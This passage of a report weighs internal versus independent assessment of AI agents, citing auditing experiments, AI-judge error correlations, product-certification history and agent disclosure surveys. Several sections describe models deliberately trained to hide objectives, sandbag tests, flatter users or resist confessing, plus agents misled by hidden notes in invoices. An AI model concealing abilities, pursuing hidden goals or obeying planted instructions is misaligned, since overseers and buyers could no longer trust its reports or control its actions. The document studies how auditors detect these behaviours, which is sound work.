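The other two experiments tested whether paying people to be accurate removes the bias. In each experiment, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. They all read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private valuation. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

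In one of these experiments, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but their estimates of this influence explained only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap. Some agents received a fixed fee, some were paid according to the sale price, and some could hope for more business from the client. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed an effect. In the other experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and the gap was still $5.2 million.

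This suggests that a flat fee would not fully remove bias from AI audits. It is also a reason to doubt internal reviewers who have no bonus at stake, because the volunteers took their clients' side even when they gained nothing by it. However, the volunteers had acted as advocates before they had to be neutral, so the experiments fit an auditor who helps a vendor fix its agent and then assesses it better than one with no history with the vendor. The $3 reward was also tiny compared with the value of a professional's reputation.

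In the Gujarat trial, new incentives and checks made the same firms much more honest, which seems to conflict with this finding. The difference is probably that pollution readings leave much less room for opinion than company valuations. AI assessments involve both factual questions and judgements. Records can show whether the purchasing agent approved a false invoice, so random re-checks would discourage an auditor from lying about it. But deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes judgement, and an assessor with a stake in the answer may get it wrong in good faith. A standard that sets numerical pass marks in advance leaves less room for this bias.

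### What access lets an assessor find

Honest assessors can only report the faults they find. Researchers test how assessors' access affects what they find by training a model to have a hidden fault, then checking whether assessors who don't know what the fault is can discover it.

Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing exercise in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Four teams with different kinds of access investigated a model that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging for auditing, but one model and four teams are far too few to estimate how much any particular kind of access helps.

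A later exercise at Britain's AI Security Institute was much less encouraging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave one team of three or four people five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities during tests. The team could study the models' answers and internal activity, and spent up to 160 hours on them. It wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the other two, so it classified only one of the five correctly.

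The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which is far more than a customer could do. This time it classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training did expose a model that the team had missed. A single correct worked example brought out the full ability of both deceptive models, but training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove deception.

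The people who built these models were deliberately trying to defeat the assessors, so the exercise is a better guide to assessing a dishonest developer than an ordinary company with an undiscovered fault. With a single team and so few models, it also can't give a reliable detection rate. Still, it shows that deep access does not guarantee a correct finding, and that false alarms matter, since they made up three of the team's four errors in the first round.

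AuditBench is a much larger test, in which an AI agent does the auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 investigations in total. At the end of each one, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

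The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat, including the ability to change the model's instructions. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. This required more access than a customer's chat window provides, but not access to the model's internals.

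Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity were less useful. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on several harder groups they barely changed the rate or lowered it. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

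The way the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools. On the hardest group of models, the auditor succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The auditor also didn't use all of its access. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could ask a model to continue plain text without the helper's assistance, it never did. Readers of an audit report can therefore learn little about the quality of the search from a list of the access the auditor received.

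These success rates are not estimates for real audits. Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger auditor might use the internal tools better. But ten guesses is generous, and deliberately trained faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. The main results also come from a single underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, tested in conversation. An auditor of the purchasing agent would also have to examine its tools, permissions and memory.

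Two other recent papers disagree about whether auditors need a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Seamless Deception* (2026), which studies language models that conceal what they know, concludes that auditors cannot rely on queries alone and should have the weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports that an AI model with a calculator carried out every step of a routine audit of medical prediction networks using only queries: choosing a reference for comparison, then searching for, measuring and describing departures from it. A few lines of code did equally well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. The AI auditor also reported random noise in the networks as faithfully as real faults.

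The two results are compatible, because a medical prediction network gives an auditor the same answer it gives a doctor, while a language model may behave differently during a test. An auditor who wants to know how often the purchasing agent obeys hidden notes can learn a lot by sending it invoices. One who suspects that the agent behaves well only during tests has good reason to ask for more access, though the exercise by Taylor and colleagues suggests that even extensive access might not settle the question.

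None of these experiments compared the findings of employees and outsiders who had the same access. They give some support to the view that insiders benefit from seeing more, but they do not show whether outsiders with the same access would do worse.

### When AI models grade AI agents

A developer that runs thousands of tests on an agent will often use an AI model, possibly one of its own, to grade the results. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a model to decide whether each guess in AuditBench was right.

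One danger is self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour text like its own. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measured bias of 0.520 for OpenAI's GPT-4. This is a score on a bias scale, not a share of wrong verdicts, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is poor evidence of how large the problem is today. Self-preference is also likely to matter more when a model rates how well the purchasing agent explained a decision, which leaves plenty of room to favour a familiar style, than when it checks whether the agent called the payment tool.

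Shared errors may be the more serious problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the panel of nine AI judges that Ghanem and Al-Bander use in their model. The panel included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On the main task, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people for each pair.

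The nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Had their errors been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Changing the wording of the instructions hardly affected the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

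This also bears on Toeda's objection that reviewers may miss the same faults because some faults are hard to find. Kohli used disagreement among the human readers as a measure of difficulty, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on the main task. That favours a shared cause within the models. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every current model, so the finding does not fully answer the objection.

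Using different vendors helped little. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. If the purchasing agent and its judge each miss 10% of faults, these correlations imply that both would miss 4.9% of faults when running on two models from the same family and 4.5% when running on models from different families. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1%.

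*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds somewhat more benefit from variety. Its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Error correlations were 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in a random element of their training, and averaged 0.24 between different models. Neither figure is close to independence, but both are far below the correlation of about 0.92 implied by the experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, where two agents ran on the same model. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but a developer probably gains most from using a different model to grade an agent, and less from searching for the ideal second vendor.

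People and ordinary software are not fully independent either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification, and those versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Kohli estimates that ten human readers were worth four to six independent ones on the sentence tasks. That is still about twice as good as the AI panel, which is a strong reason to keep some people in the process.

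Both studies of AI panels tested short judgements about text, and correlations could be higher or lower when a model reviews a long record of an agent's actions. A developer can test its own judge by having people grade a random sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then publishing how often the judge passed a run that the people failed. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, because those runs contain the faults it missed. A customer who knows only that three AI judges approved the purchasing agent should count them as about 1.7 independent judges at Kohli's average correlation, and fewer if they share the agent's model.

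### Whether people trust better checks more

Surveys show strong public support for independent checks on AI. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favoured mandatory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if this slowed development. They also cite a 2025 Fathom survey in which 67% of respondents had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. Fathom campaigns for these organisations, so its figure deserves some caution.

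These answers concern policy. They don't show whether a certificate makes anyone trust a particular agent, or whether people distinguish a careful audit from a superficial one. People can support "independent" standards without asking who chose the assessor or what the assessor could see. An experiment could test this by showing buyers the same purchasing agent with a self-declaration, a certificate from an auditor the vendor paid, or a detailed report from an auditor somebody else appointed. If all three raised buyers' confidence equally, vendors would have little commercial reason to pay for the best one.

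In the Gujarat trial, experienced readers' trust in audits seems to have depended on the audits' quality. Before the reform, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most of the reports only a cursory review. Once the audits improved, the most polluting plants cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to believe the new reports. These readers had dealt with the audits for over a decade and could compare them with the regulator's own inspections, but a company buying its first AI agent has no such experience or means of comparison.

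## What the record of other industries shows

Makers of lamps, chemicals and aircraft have assessed themselves, or paid others to assess them, for much longer than developers of AI agents have. Their history helps explain when each kind of assessment has missed faults and what people did about it, but we can't use it to estimate a failure rate for AI.

### Self-declared and certified electrical products

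In the European Union, the manufacturer of a lamp or a toaster can declare that the product complies with the law and attach the CE mark without involving an outside body, much like a provider using internal control under the AI Act. In the United States, most electrical equipment in workplaces needs approval from an independent laboratory. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories qualify and audits them every year.

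In 2008 the European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' declarations instead of certification by testing laboratories. OSHA invited comments, received 74 and refused. *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) gives its reasons. American law requires a high degree of protection for workers, and OSHA thought that supporters of the change had not shown that declarations would provide it. But OSHA also reported that commenters agreed that nobody in the United States or Europe had data that could distinguish the safety of certified equipment from that of other equipment. The refusal therefore depended on OSHA placing the burden of proof on supporters of the change, and OSHA said explicitly that it was not calling the European system deficient.

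The injury figures OSHA found appear unfavorable to self-declaration, which the EU allows, but the comparison is uncertain. In 2005, contact with electric current from machines, tools, appliances or light fixtures kept 0.46 American workers per 100,000 off work for three days or more. In the EU, electrical problems caused by equipment failure kept 0.87 per 100,000 off work for more than three days. OSHA warned that the two categories might not match, that the countries collected the figures in different ways, and that neither figure is a count of injuries from products that broke the rules. European mains voltage is also about twice the American level, which can make a shock worse regardless of who tested the appliance.

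Product tests provide more direct evidence. In a project that began in 2006, inspectors from 15 EU countries tested 226 portable lamps. They found technical faults in 162 (72%) and rated the faults in 74 as serious. The declaration or technical file was often missing or didn't match the lamp. In a second project, inspectors from 20 countries tested 210 extension cords. About one in six met every requirement, and about 58% were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or a recall.

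The inspectors had chosen lamps and extension cords partly because these products had caused trouble before, so their results can't be applied to electrical goods in general. They also had no certified products for comparison. But they did show that a manufacturer's declaration can be nearly worthless in a market with many sellers of cheap goods.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the laboratories that OSHA recognises, reported that between 14% and 45% of products, depending on the type, failed its first test. It estimated that at least 20% of the products it received would have gone on sale with faults if it had not reviewed them. The European Commission fairly objected that careful manufacturers test and correct prototypes under either system, so failing UL's first test does not mean a product would have gone on sale with faults. Manufacturers may also check their products less carefully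 when they know UL will test them. OSHA doubted that manufacturers would find as many faults as the laboratories do, but neither side had data on the faults that remained.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the testing industry. IFIA, a federation of more than 60 testing and certification companies, surveyed small household appliances from 2014 to 2016 (IFIA, 2018). It found safety-critical failures, meaning a high risk of fire or permanent injury, in 17% of self-declared products and in less than 1% of certified ones.

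The comparison mixes the effect of certification with differences in standards, voltage and shops, because most of the self-declared products came from Europe and most of the certified ones from the United States. Manufacturers that pay for certification may also be more careful to begin with. A gap this large would be nearly conclusive if the two groups were otherwise alike. IFIA gave no sample size with these percentages, and its members earn their living from certification.

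IFIA later merged into TIC Council, which ran another survey in 2022. Its members bought 120 CE-marked products in ordinary shops and sent them to an independent laboratory. The laboratory found that 85 did not comply, and that 28 of those could injure someone or damage property, according to Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023). The survey included no certified products, so it can't show that certification would have helped.

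Intertek, a testing company that took part, also reported that the share of dangerous products had risen from 17% to 23%. With a random sample of 120, the margin of error on the second figure would be about eight percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. The date of the earlier survey is also uncertain, since Intertek gives it as 2017 and BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* gives it as 2012.

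The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a British government body without the same commercial interest, tested 700 products between October 2021 and March 2022 and found that 360 of them (51%) complied fully. Of the 350 products bought in shops, 191 complied, compared with 169 of the 350 bought online. Some of the failures concerned labels that would probably not affect anyone's safety (OPSS, *Product safety baseline compliance research*). These results support the testing industry's view that non-compliance is common, but not its view that certification is the solution, because the overall figure does not separate certified products from self-declared ones.

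A tester's incentives can affect the results even when the test is the same. In the Gujarat trial, engineers who repeated the auditors' pollution readings got very different results. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for technology companies, overlooks this when it argues that outside bodies add nothing to safety because they apply the same tests as manufacturers.

DIGITALEUROPE also quotes a better argument from the European Commission, which said in 2008 that properly enforcing existing law may improve safety more than certification does. But Commission staff admitted around the same time that enforcement was unsatisfactory, and it costs money. IFIA cites an OSHA estimate that policing manufacturers' declarations would cost the agency about $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for supervising the laboratories. The comparison understates the cost of certification because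 it omits the fees manufacturers pay the laboratories, but it does show that self-declaration is cheap for a government only if it does little checking.

Taken together, this evidence suggests that outside certification does reduce dangerous faults in cheap, mass-produced goods. Nobody knows by how much.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster in India, because the public had come to think badly of chemical companies. Members promised to follow codes of practice on the environment, health and safety. In its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for members who broke their promises and did not require outside certification.

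King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution of members and non-members in this period. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Companies had not joined at random, so membership may not have caused the difference. A later review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), discussed several ways these programmes go wrong. A company with a poor record may join to improve its image, another may relax once it belongs, and any member can benefit from the industry's better reputation while leaving the hard work to others. The first problem would make members look worse even if the programme changed nobody's behaviour, whereas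 the other two would mean that members did less than they had promised.

The programme might have looked like a success without non-members for comparison. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI. If developers who sign a safety pledge have fewer incidents the following year, that is evidence that the pledge worked only if their record improved more than that of developers who did not sign.

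An industry representative answered that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. King thinks such changes help. He writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care to improve. This is plausible, but their 2000 study covers only the years before the change, so it can't be used to judge whether the outside checks reduced pollution.

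The White House accord also lacks sanctions, though its external auditors and board committees could find out whether a company is keeping its promises.

### Website trust seals

Outside certification can also attract untrustworthy applicants. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organisations that certified websites and let them display a seal. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. He judged trustworthiness using findings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads.

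A shop that takes orders and collects personal details needs a seal more than a hobbyist's home page does and has more opportunities to mistreat visitors, which could explain the difference. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained large and statistically significant.

"More than twice as likely" is a relative figure, so most of the certified sites may still have been trustworthy. If 2% of uncertified sites were untrustworthy, for example, a rate of just over 4% among certified sites would fit. Edelman attributes his result to adverse selection, in which a lax certifier attracts the sellers who most need to look respectable, so it doesn't mean that the seal made any site worse.

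In the certification models of Strausz and Lizzeri, good sellers buy certificates and bad ones do not, provided the certifier can tell them apart. If almost anyone can pass, the certificate is worth most to a seller that customers have reason to distrust. An unknown vendor of purchasing agents would gain more from an easily obtained certificate than an established company with satisfied customers would.

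TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. The required changes are an argument for the seal, because they may have improved the sites. The rejection rate is a weaker argument, because it gives little information about the applicants who passed. TRUSTe also pointed out that its standards dealt with consumer privacy. A site might follow an acceptable privacy policy and still offer a harmful download, so a seal could correctly show that a site met the standards but mislead users about its safety.

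Edelman thought the fees were part of the problem. His *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* notes that certifiers are unlikely to write tough rules when they earn money for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. But certifiers that sell to the same market can still differ in strictness. A competitor, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that its seal had positive but limited value.

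A buyer considering a certified AI agent could therefore ask the certifier how many applicants fail, what they fail on, and whether certified agents have fewer incidents than uncertified ones of the same kind. The certifier needs that last comparison to know whether its scheme works.

### Voluntary safety reports after the Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software could not recognise all pedestrians, and the operator behind the wheel was probably watching a streamed video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, identified an inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit as a safety issue. It listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport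 department among the factors that contributed to the crash, along with Herzberg's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk.

The investigators then looked at how the federal government supervised such tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had published guidance with 12 safety elements and encouraged developers to submit self-assessments based on them. The guidance contained no measures for deciding whether a developer had met its safety goals. Submission was voluntary, and NHTSA neither evaluated nor approved the reports, as an NTSB investigator explained in FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*.

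By November 2019 only 16 developers had filed a report, although 62 companies had permits to test in California alone, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019). FreightWaves later put the figure at 23 of 66 permit holders. The investigator described some of the reports as quite detailed and technical, and others as "marketing brochures".

Developers' own staff had full access to information about their cars, but NHTSA saw only what a company chose to send. NHTSA also had no procedure for judging the reports, so a developer faced no consequences for a bad one, and a serious developer got little reward for a good one. The same could happen with public questionnaires about AI agents if nobody checks the answers.

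The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory before any test on public roads and evaluate whether they included appropriate safeguards. This meant review by a competent outsider rather than a third-party audit. Such a review is much cheaper than a full audit, but a reviewer who works only from documents may still miss a great deal. For example, a well-written report might not have revealed that an operator watched videos at work.

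NHTSA replied that it would carefully review the recommendations and pointed out that every vehicle then on the road needed a fully attentive operator (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019). Uber promised in August 2020 to make more safety information public, and filed an updated report with NHTSA (Laing, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, 2020). Another developer has since bought Uber's self-driving unit.

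In April 2024 the NTSB closed a separate recommendation that Uber's unit complete a formal safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still cites a lack of federal safety standards and meaningful testing protocols. Some states have filled part of the gap with their own requirements, but many have not. The publicity changed Uber's disclosures much faster than it changed the rules for other companies.

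### Boeing's delegated reviewers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but American law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. According to AirInsight, Boeing employees known as authorised representatives had permission to check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. They were internal reviewers who, unusually, also had a duty to a regulator.

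The US House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes for 18 months. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, which blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

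The representatives were close enough to the design work to notice problems. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes (Business Jet Traveler). In this case the internal reviewer had the access needed to find a possible fault, but the reporting failed. Reporting is rightly a separate step in the theoretical models.

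The House Transportation Committee's (2020) preliminary findings, published six months earlier, also describe production pressure on Boeing's employees and conflicts of interest among the representatives. A representative who reported a serious problem to the FAA might delay an aircraft that their employer badly wanted to sell.

The FAA could overrule the representatives. However, its managers sometimes overruled its own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). An outside assessor can therefore be formally independent and have competent staff, yet still give way if its managers want to please the company. A customer evaluating an AI audit firm should ask who can change a finding after the technical staff have written it.

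Boeing also withheld relevant evidence that the rules did not require it to share. In a simulator, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, activated unexpectedly. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* condemned Boeing for withholding this result and argued for a legal duty to disclose such information. An AI developer could likewise leave an unfavorable test result out of an assessment, unless the standard requires it to disclose every test.

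The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe" (Good Morning America). Better reviewers might not have been enough, because the rules they checked against were also inadequate.

Boeing said after the report that change was hard but it was committed to the work. The FAA defended its certification processes, which it said had consistently produced safe designs, but welcomed the scrutiny (AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). The FAA's defence has some force. The committee studied a disaster, so we can't tell from its report how many faults delegated reviewers caught in other aircraft, or whether FAA staff would have caught more.

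Congress passed a law to reform certification but kept delegation. An expert panel later reviewed how manufacturers were using their delegated powers. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit of representatives, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and lay-offs. A Senate committee was still examining the arrangement in April 2024 (Cantwell (2024), in *Sen. Cantwell Remarks*).

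For an AI developer, this suggests practical tests of an internal team's independence. The people whose product is under review should not set the reviewers' pay or be able to fire them. Reviewers should also have a duty to report serious findings to someone outside product management, such as the board, so that reporting is a normal part of their work and doesn't look like disloyalty.

### The allegations against Delve

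Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that automates much of the work of obtaining SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 information security certificates and similar documents. In 2026 an anonymous writer accused it of generating identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and sending certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputed the accusations and said the reports were similar because the industry uses standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

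Several customers, including Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to other suppliers. All three sell AI products, so the dispute concerns documents that buyers of AI may have relied on. In a statement on 4 April, Delve said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier. Delve has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, according to an Economic Times article relayed by Infinity Compliance. These departures do not establish that the accusations are true, because customers and investors can leave a company merely to protect their own reputations.

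Delve's explanation could account for some of the resemblance. Companies that use the same cloud services often have the same controls, and an auditor may describe its tests of those controls in the same words. Identical results would be much harder to explain, especially if they included the same dates or exceptions. A buyer with two reports from one auditor can compare them in an hour.

If the accusations are correct, the problem was the auditors' limited access to evidence. An auditor who receives invented evidence and never examines the client's systems can follow every step of a checklist and still reach a false conclusion. Such an audit would score no higher than 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, even though a separate firm carried it out.

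It is also unclear who would have stepped in. The client could have rejected a report it knew was wrong, but it had wanted the report to help win customers. Those customers usually saw only the finished document. Accreditation bodies have little power over firms that never applied to them. In this case an anonymous writer filled the role of a supervisor, and buyers can't count on that happening.

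Many AI vendors will want similar help preparing for an audit. Software that gathers records is fine, but it is risky to let the same company collect the evidence and arrange the auditor. An auditor of the purchasing agent can reduce this risk by taking logs directly from the system and sending some hidden notes itself. The report should then include details that could only have come from that agent, such as the model version and the invoices it handled wrongly.

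### Which lessons carry over to agents that change weekly

The percentages from electrical goods do not apply to AI agents. Inspectors check a lamp against a mature standard with measurable requirements, and the lamp changes little after it leaves the factory. Standards for AI agents are new, and an agent may change within a week of being assessed.

An AI agent's situation is closer to that of a steam iron in an old dispute between the European Commission and OSHA. The Commission said the iron was the only electrical product to have caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years. A third party had tested it, but it had been modified during production. OSHA doubted the claim because the Commission had not said which records it had searched. Still, the case shows how an accurate certificate can go out of date. American laboratories guard against this by inspecting each factory two to four times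 a year, which is too infrequent for an agent that changes weekly. If an assessor tests the agent once a quarter, 12 of every 13 versions are released without an outside test.

An assessor can test software remotely and automatically, which is an advantage over testing lamps. TIC Council (2026) wants regulators and accreditation bodies to allow continuous monitoring, remote validation and simulations. Its members would sell these services, but the idea suits AI agents well. An outside assessor could keep a collection of hidden notes and test every new version of the purchasing agent against it before release. The assessor would have to keep the collection private and change it over time, or the vendor could train the agent to pass those particular tests.

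Automatic tests are better at catching known faults that return than at catching new ones, so people would still need to re-examine the agent after a large change. The assessor would also need to check that customers are using the version it tested, which is the software equivalent of a factory inspection.

Enforcement after release could work better for agents than it has for lamps. European authorities have often struggled to identify the maker of a faulty product, whereas the customer of a hosted agent has a contract with a known vendor. That vendor can also withdraw a faulty version from all customers at once, which makes self-assessment easier to justify for agents whose mistakes are easy to reverse. Withdrawal helps little if the agent has already paid a fraudulent supplier, or if the fault lies in a model that another company controls.

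The lessons about people's incentives depend least on how often a product changes. A certifier paid only for approvals has the same incentive to approve whether it certifies websites or AI agents, and an internal reviewer can fear for their job in any industry. Frequent releases may even add to the pressure, because a reviewer of weekly releases could face a small conflict every week and easily give way each time, whereas a dispute over delaying an aircraft is rare and very public. A company could protect its reviewers by having a failed test block the release automatically, requiring a named executive outside the product team to approve any exception, and sending the board a list of exceptions.

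## What developers of AI agents publish about their own checks

Most buyers of an AI agent never meet its reviewers or see which exceptions they granted, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes. Developers tend to publish much more about what their agents can do than about how they checked the agents' safety.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could work with little supervision, make changes through their tools and handle many kinds of task. Each agent also had to be available to the public, usable without engineering skills and prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. Thirteen of the agents automate business work, 12 are chat assistants with tools, and five operate a browser, phone or computer. The purchasing agent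 would be too specialised to qualify, but a company could build one on any of several business platforms in the index.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation, papers and demonstrations, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They did not test how any agent behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct mistakes, but only 23% replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

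| Public information the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | 25 |
| A reward scheme or other channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A company safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

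The four agents with their own safety document, known as a system card, were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers relied on documents about the underlying model or published nothing. The researchers warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers and regulators.

Far more developers cite a compliance standard than publish a safety result, and these standards usually cover only the company's controls. Developers that mention outside testing may still give little detail about it. For example, HubSpot names the firm that ran security tests on its Breeze agents, but doesn't publish the method or the results.

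Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no information for 135 of these 240 entries. The missing share was highest for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). One reason may be that developers of business platforms share responsibility with their customers. Developers can't foresee every use and customers can't inspect the model, so each may expect the other to do the testing.

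### Why a blank entry does not mean an untested agent

The researchers wrote "none" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "none found" when they had only failed to find it. A developer may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, so readers cannot tell from the index how many of the 25 developers that published no internal safety results ran good tests. The researchers read only English and Mandarin, so they may also have missed documents in other languages.

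Of 30 developers, 25 publish no safety results, so a buyer has little reason to think worse of any one of them for not publishing. The buyer would have more reason for suspicion if most developers published their results.

How much a developer discloses is also a poor measure of how safe its agent is, so buyers can't use it to rank agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus had information in just one, but both were among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. This does not make the two equally safe, since researchers look harder at popular products, and a developer that invites reports of flaws will receive more of them.

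The index is therefore good evidence of what the public could find out about 30 prominent agents, but very weak evidence of how many of them were dangerous. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to impose structured requirements. The counts easily support the first claim, but the case for requirements depends on whether buyers would learn anything useful from the required documents, which a count of missing documents can't show.

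### Earlier and later surveys

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information about what agents could do and little about their safety. The second edition used different criteria and covered fewer agents, so comparing the counts in the two editions would not show whether developers had become more open. The general pattern persisted, although the total number of agents grew quickly.

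The AI Agent Index (2025) website presents the 2025 edition as the updated one. Its figures are almost a year old, and developers have since replaced many of the models these agents ran on.

More recent surveys have tested behaviour instead of counting documents. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on AIRQ, a review of 100 agents in commercial use, in which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. This is close to the purchasing agent's problem with hidden notes. If the figure is even roughly right, many developers either did not test for this attack or released agents that failed. But the percentage depends heavily on how hostile the document was and what counted as withstanding it, so a buyer can't take 89% as the chance that a particular agent will fail.

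In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as agents. Models whose weights anyone can download did worst. A buyer who knows only that an agent runs on "a leading model" therefore knows less about its behavior than it may seem. Outside tests like these can reveal a fault that a developer has not disclosed, but not whether the developer already knew about it.

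### Developers' reports compared with outside evaluations

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers report with what others publish about the same kinds of risk. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own models alongside its competitors'.

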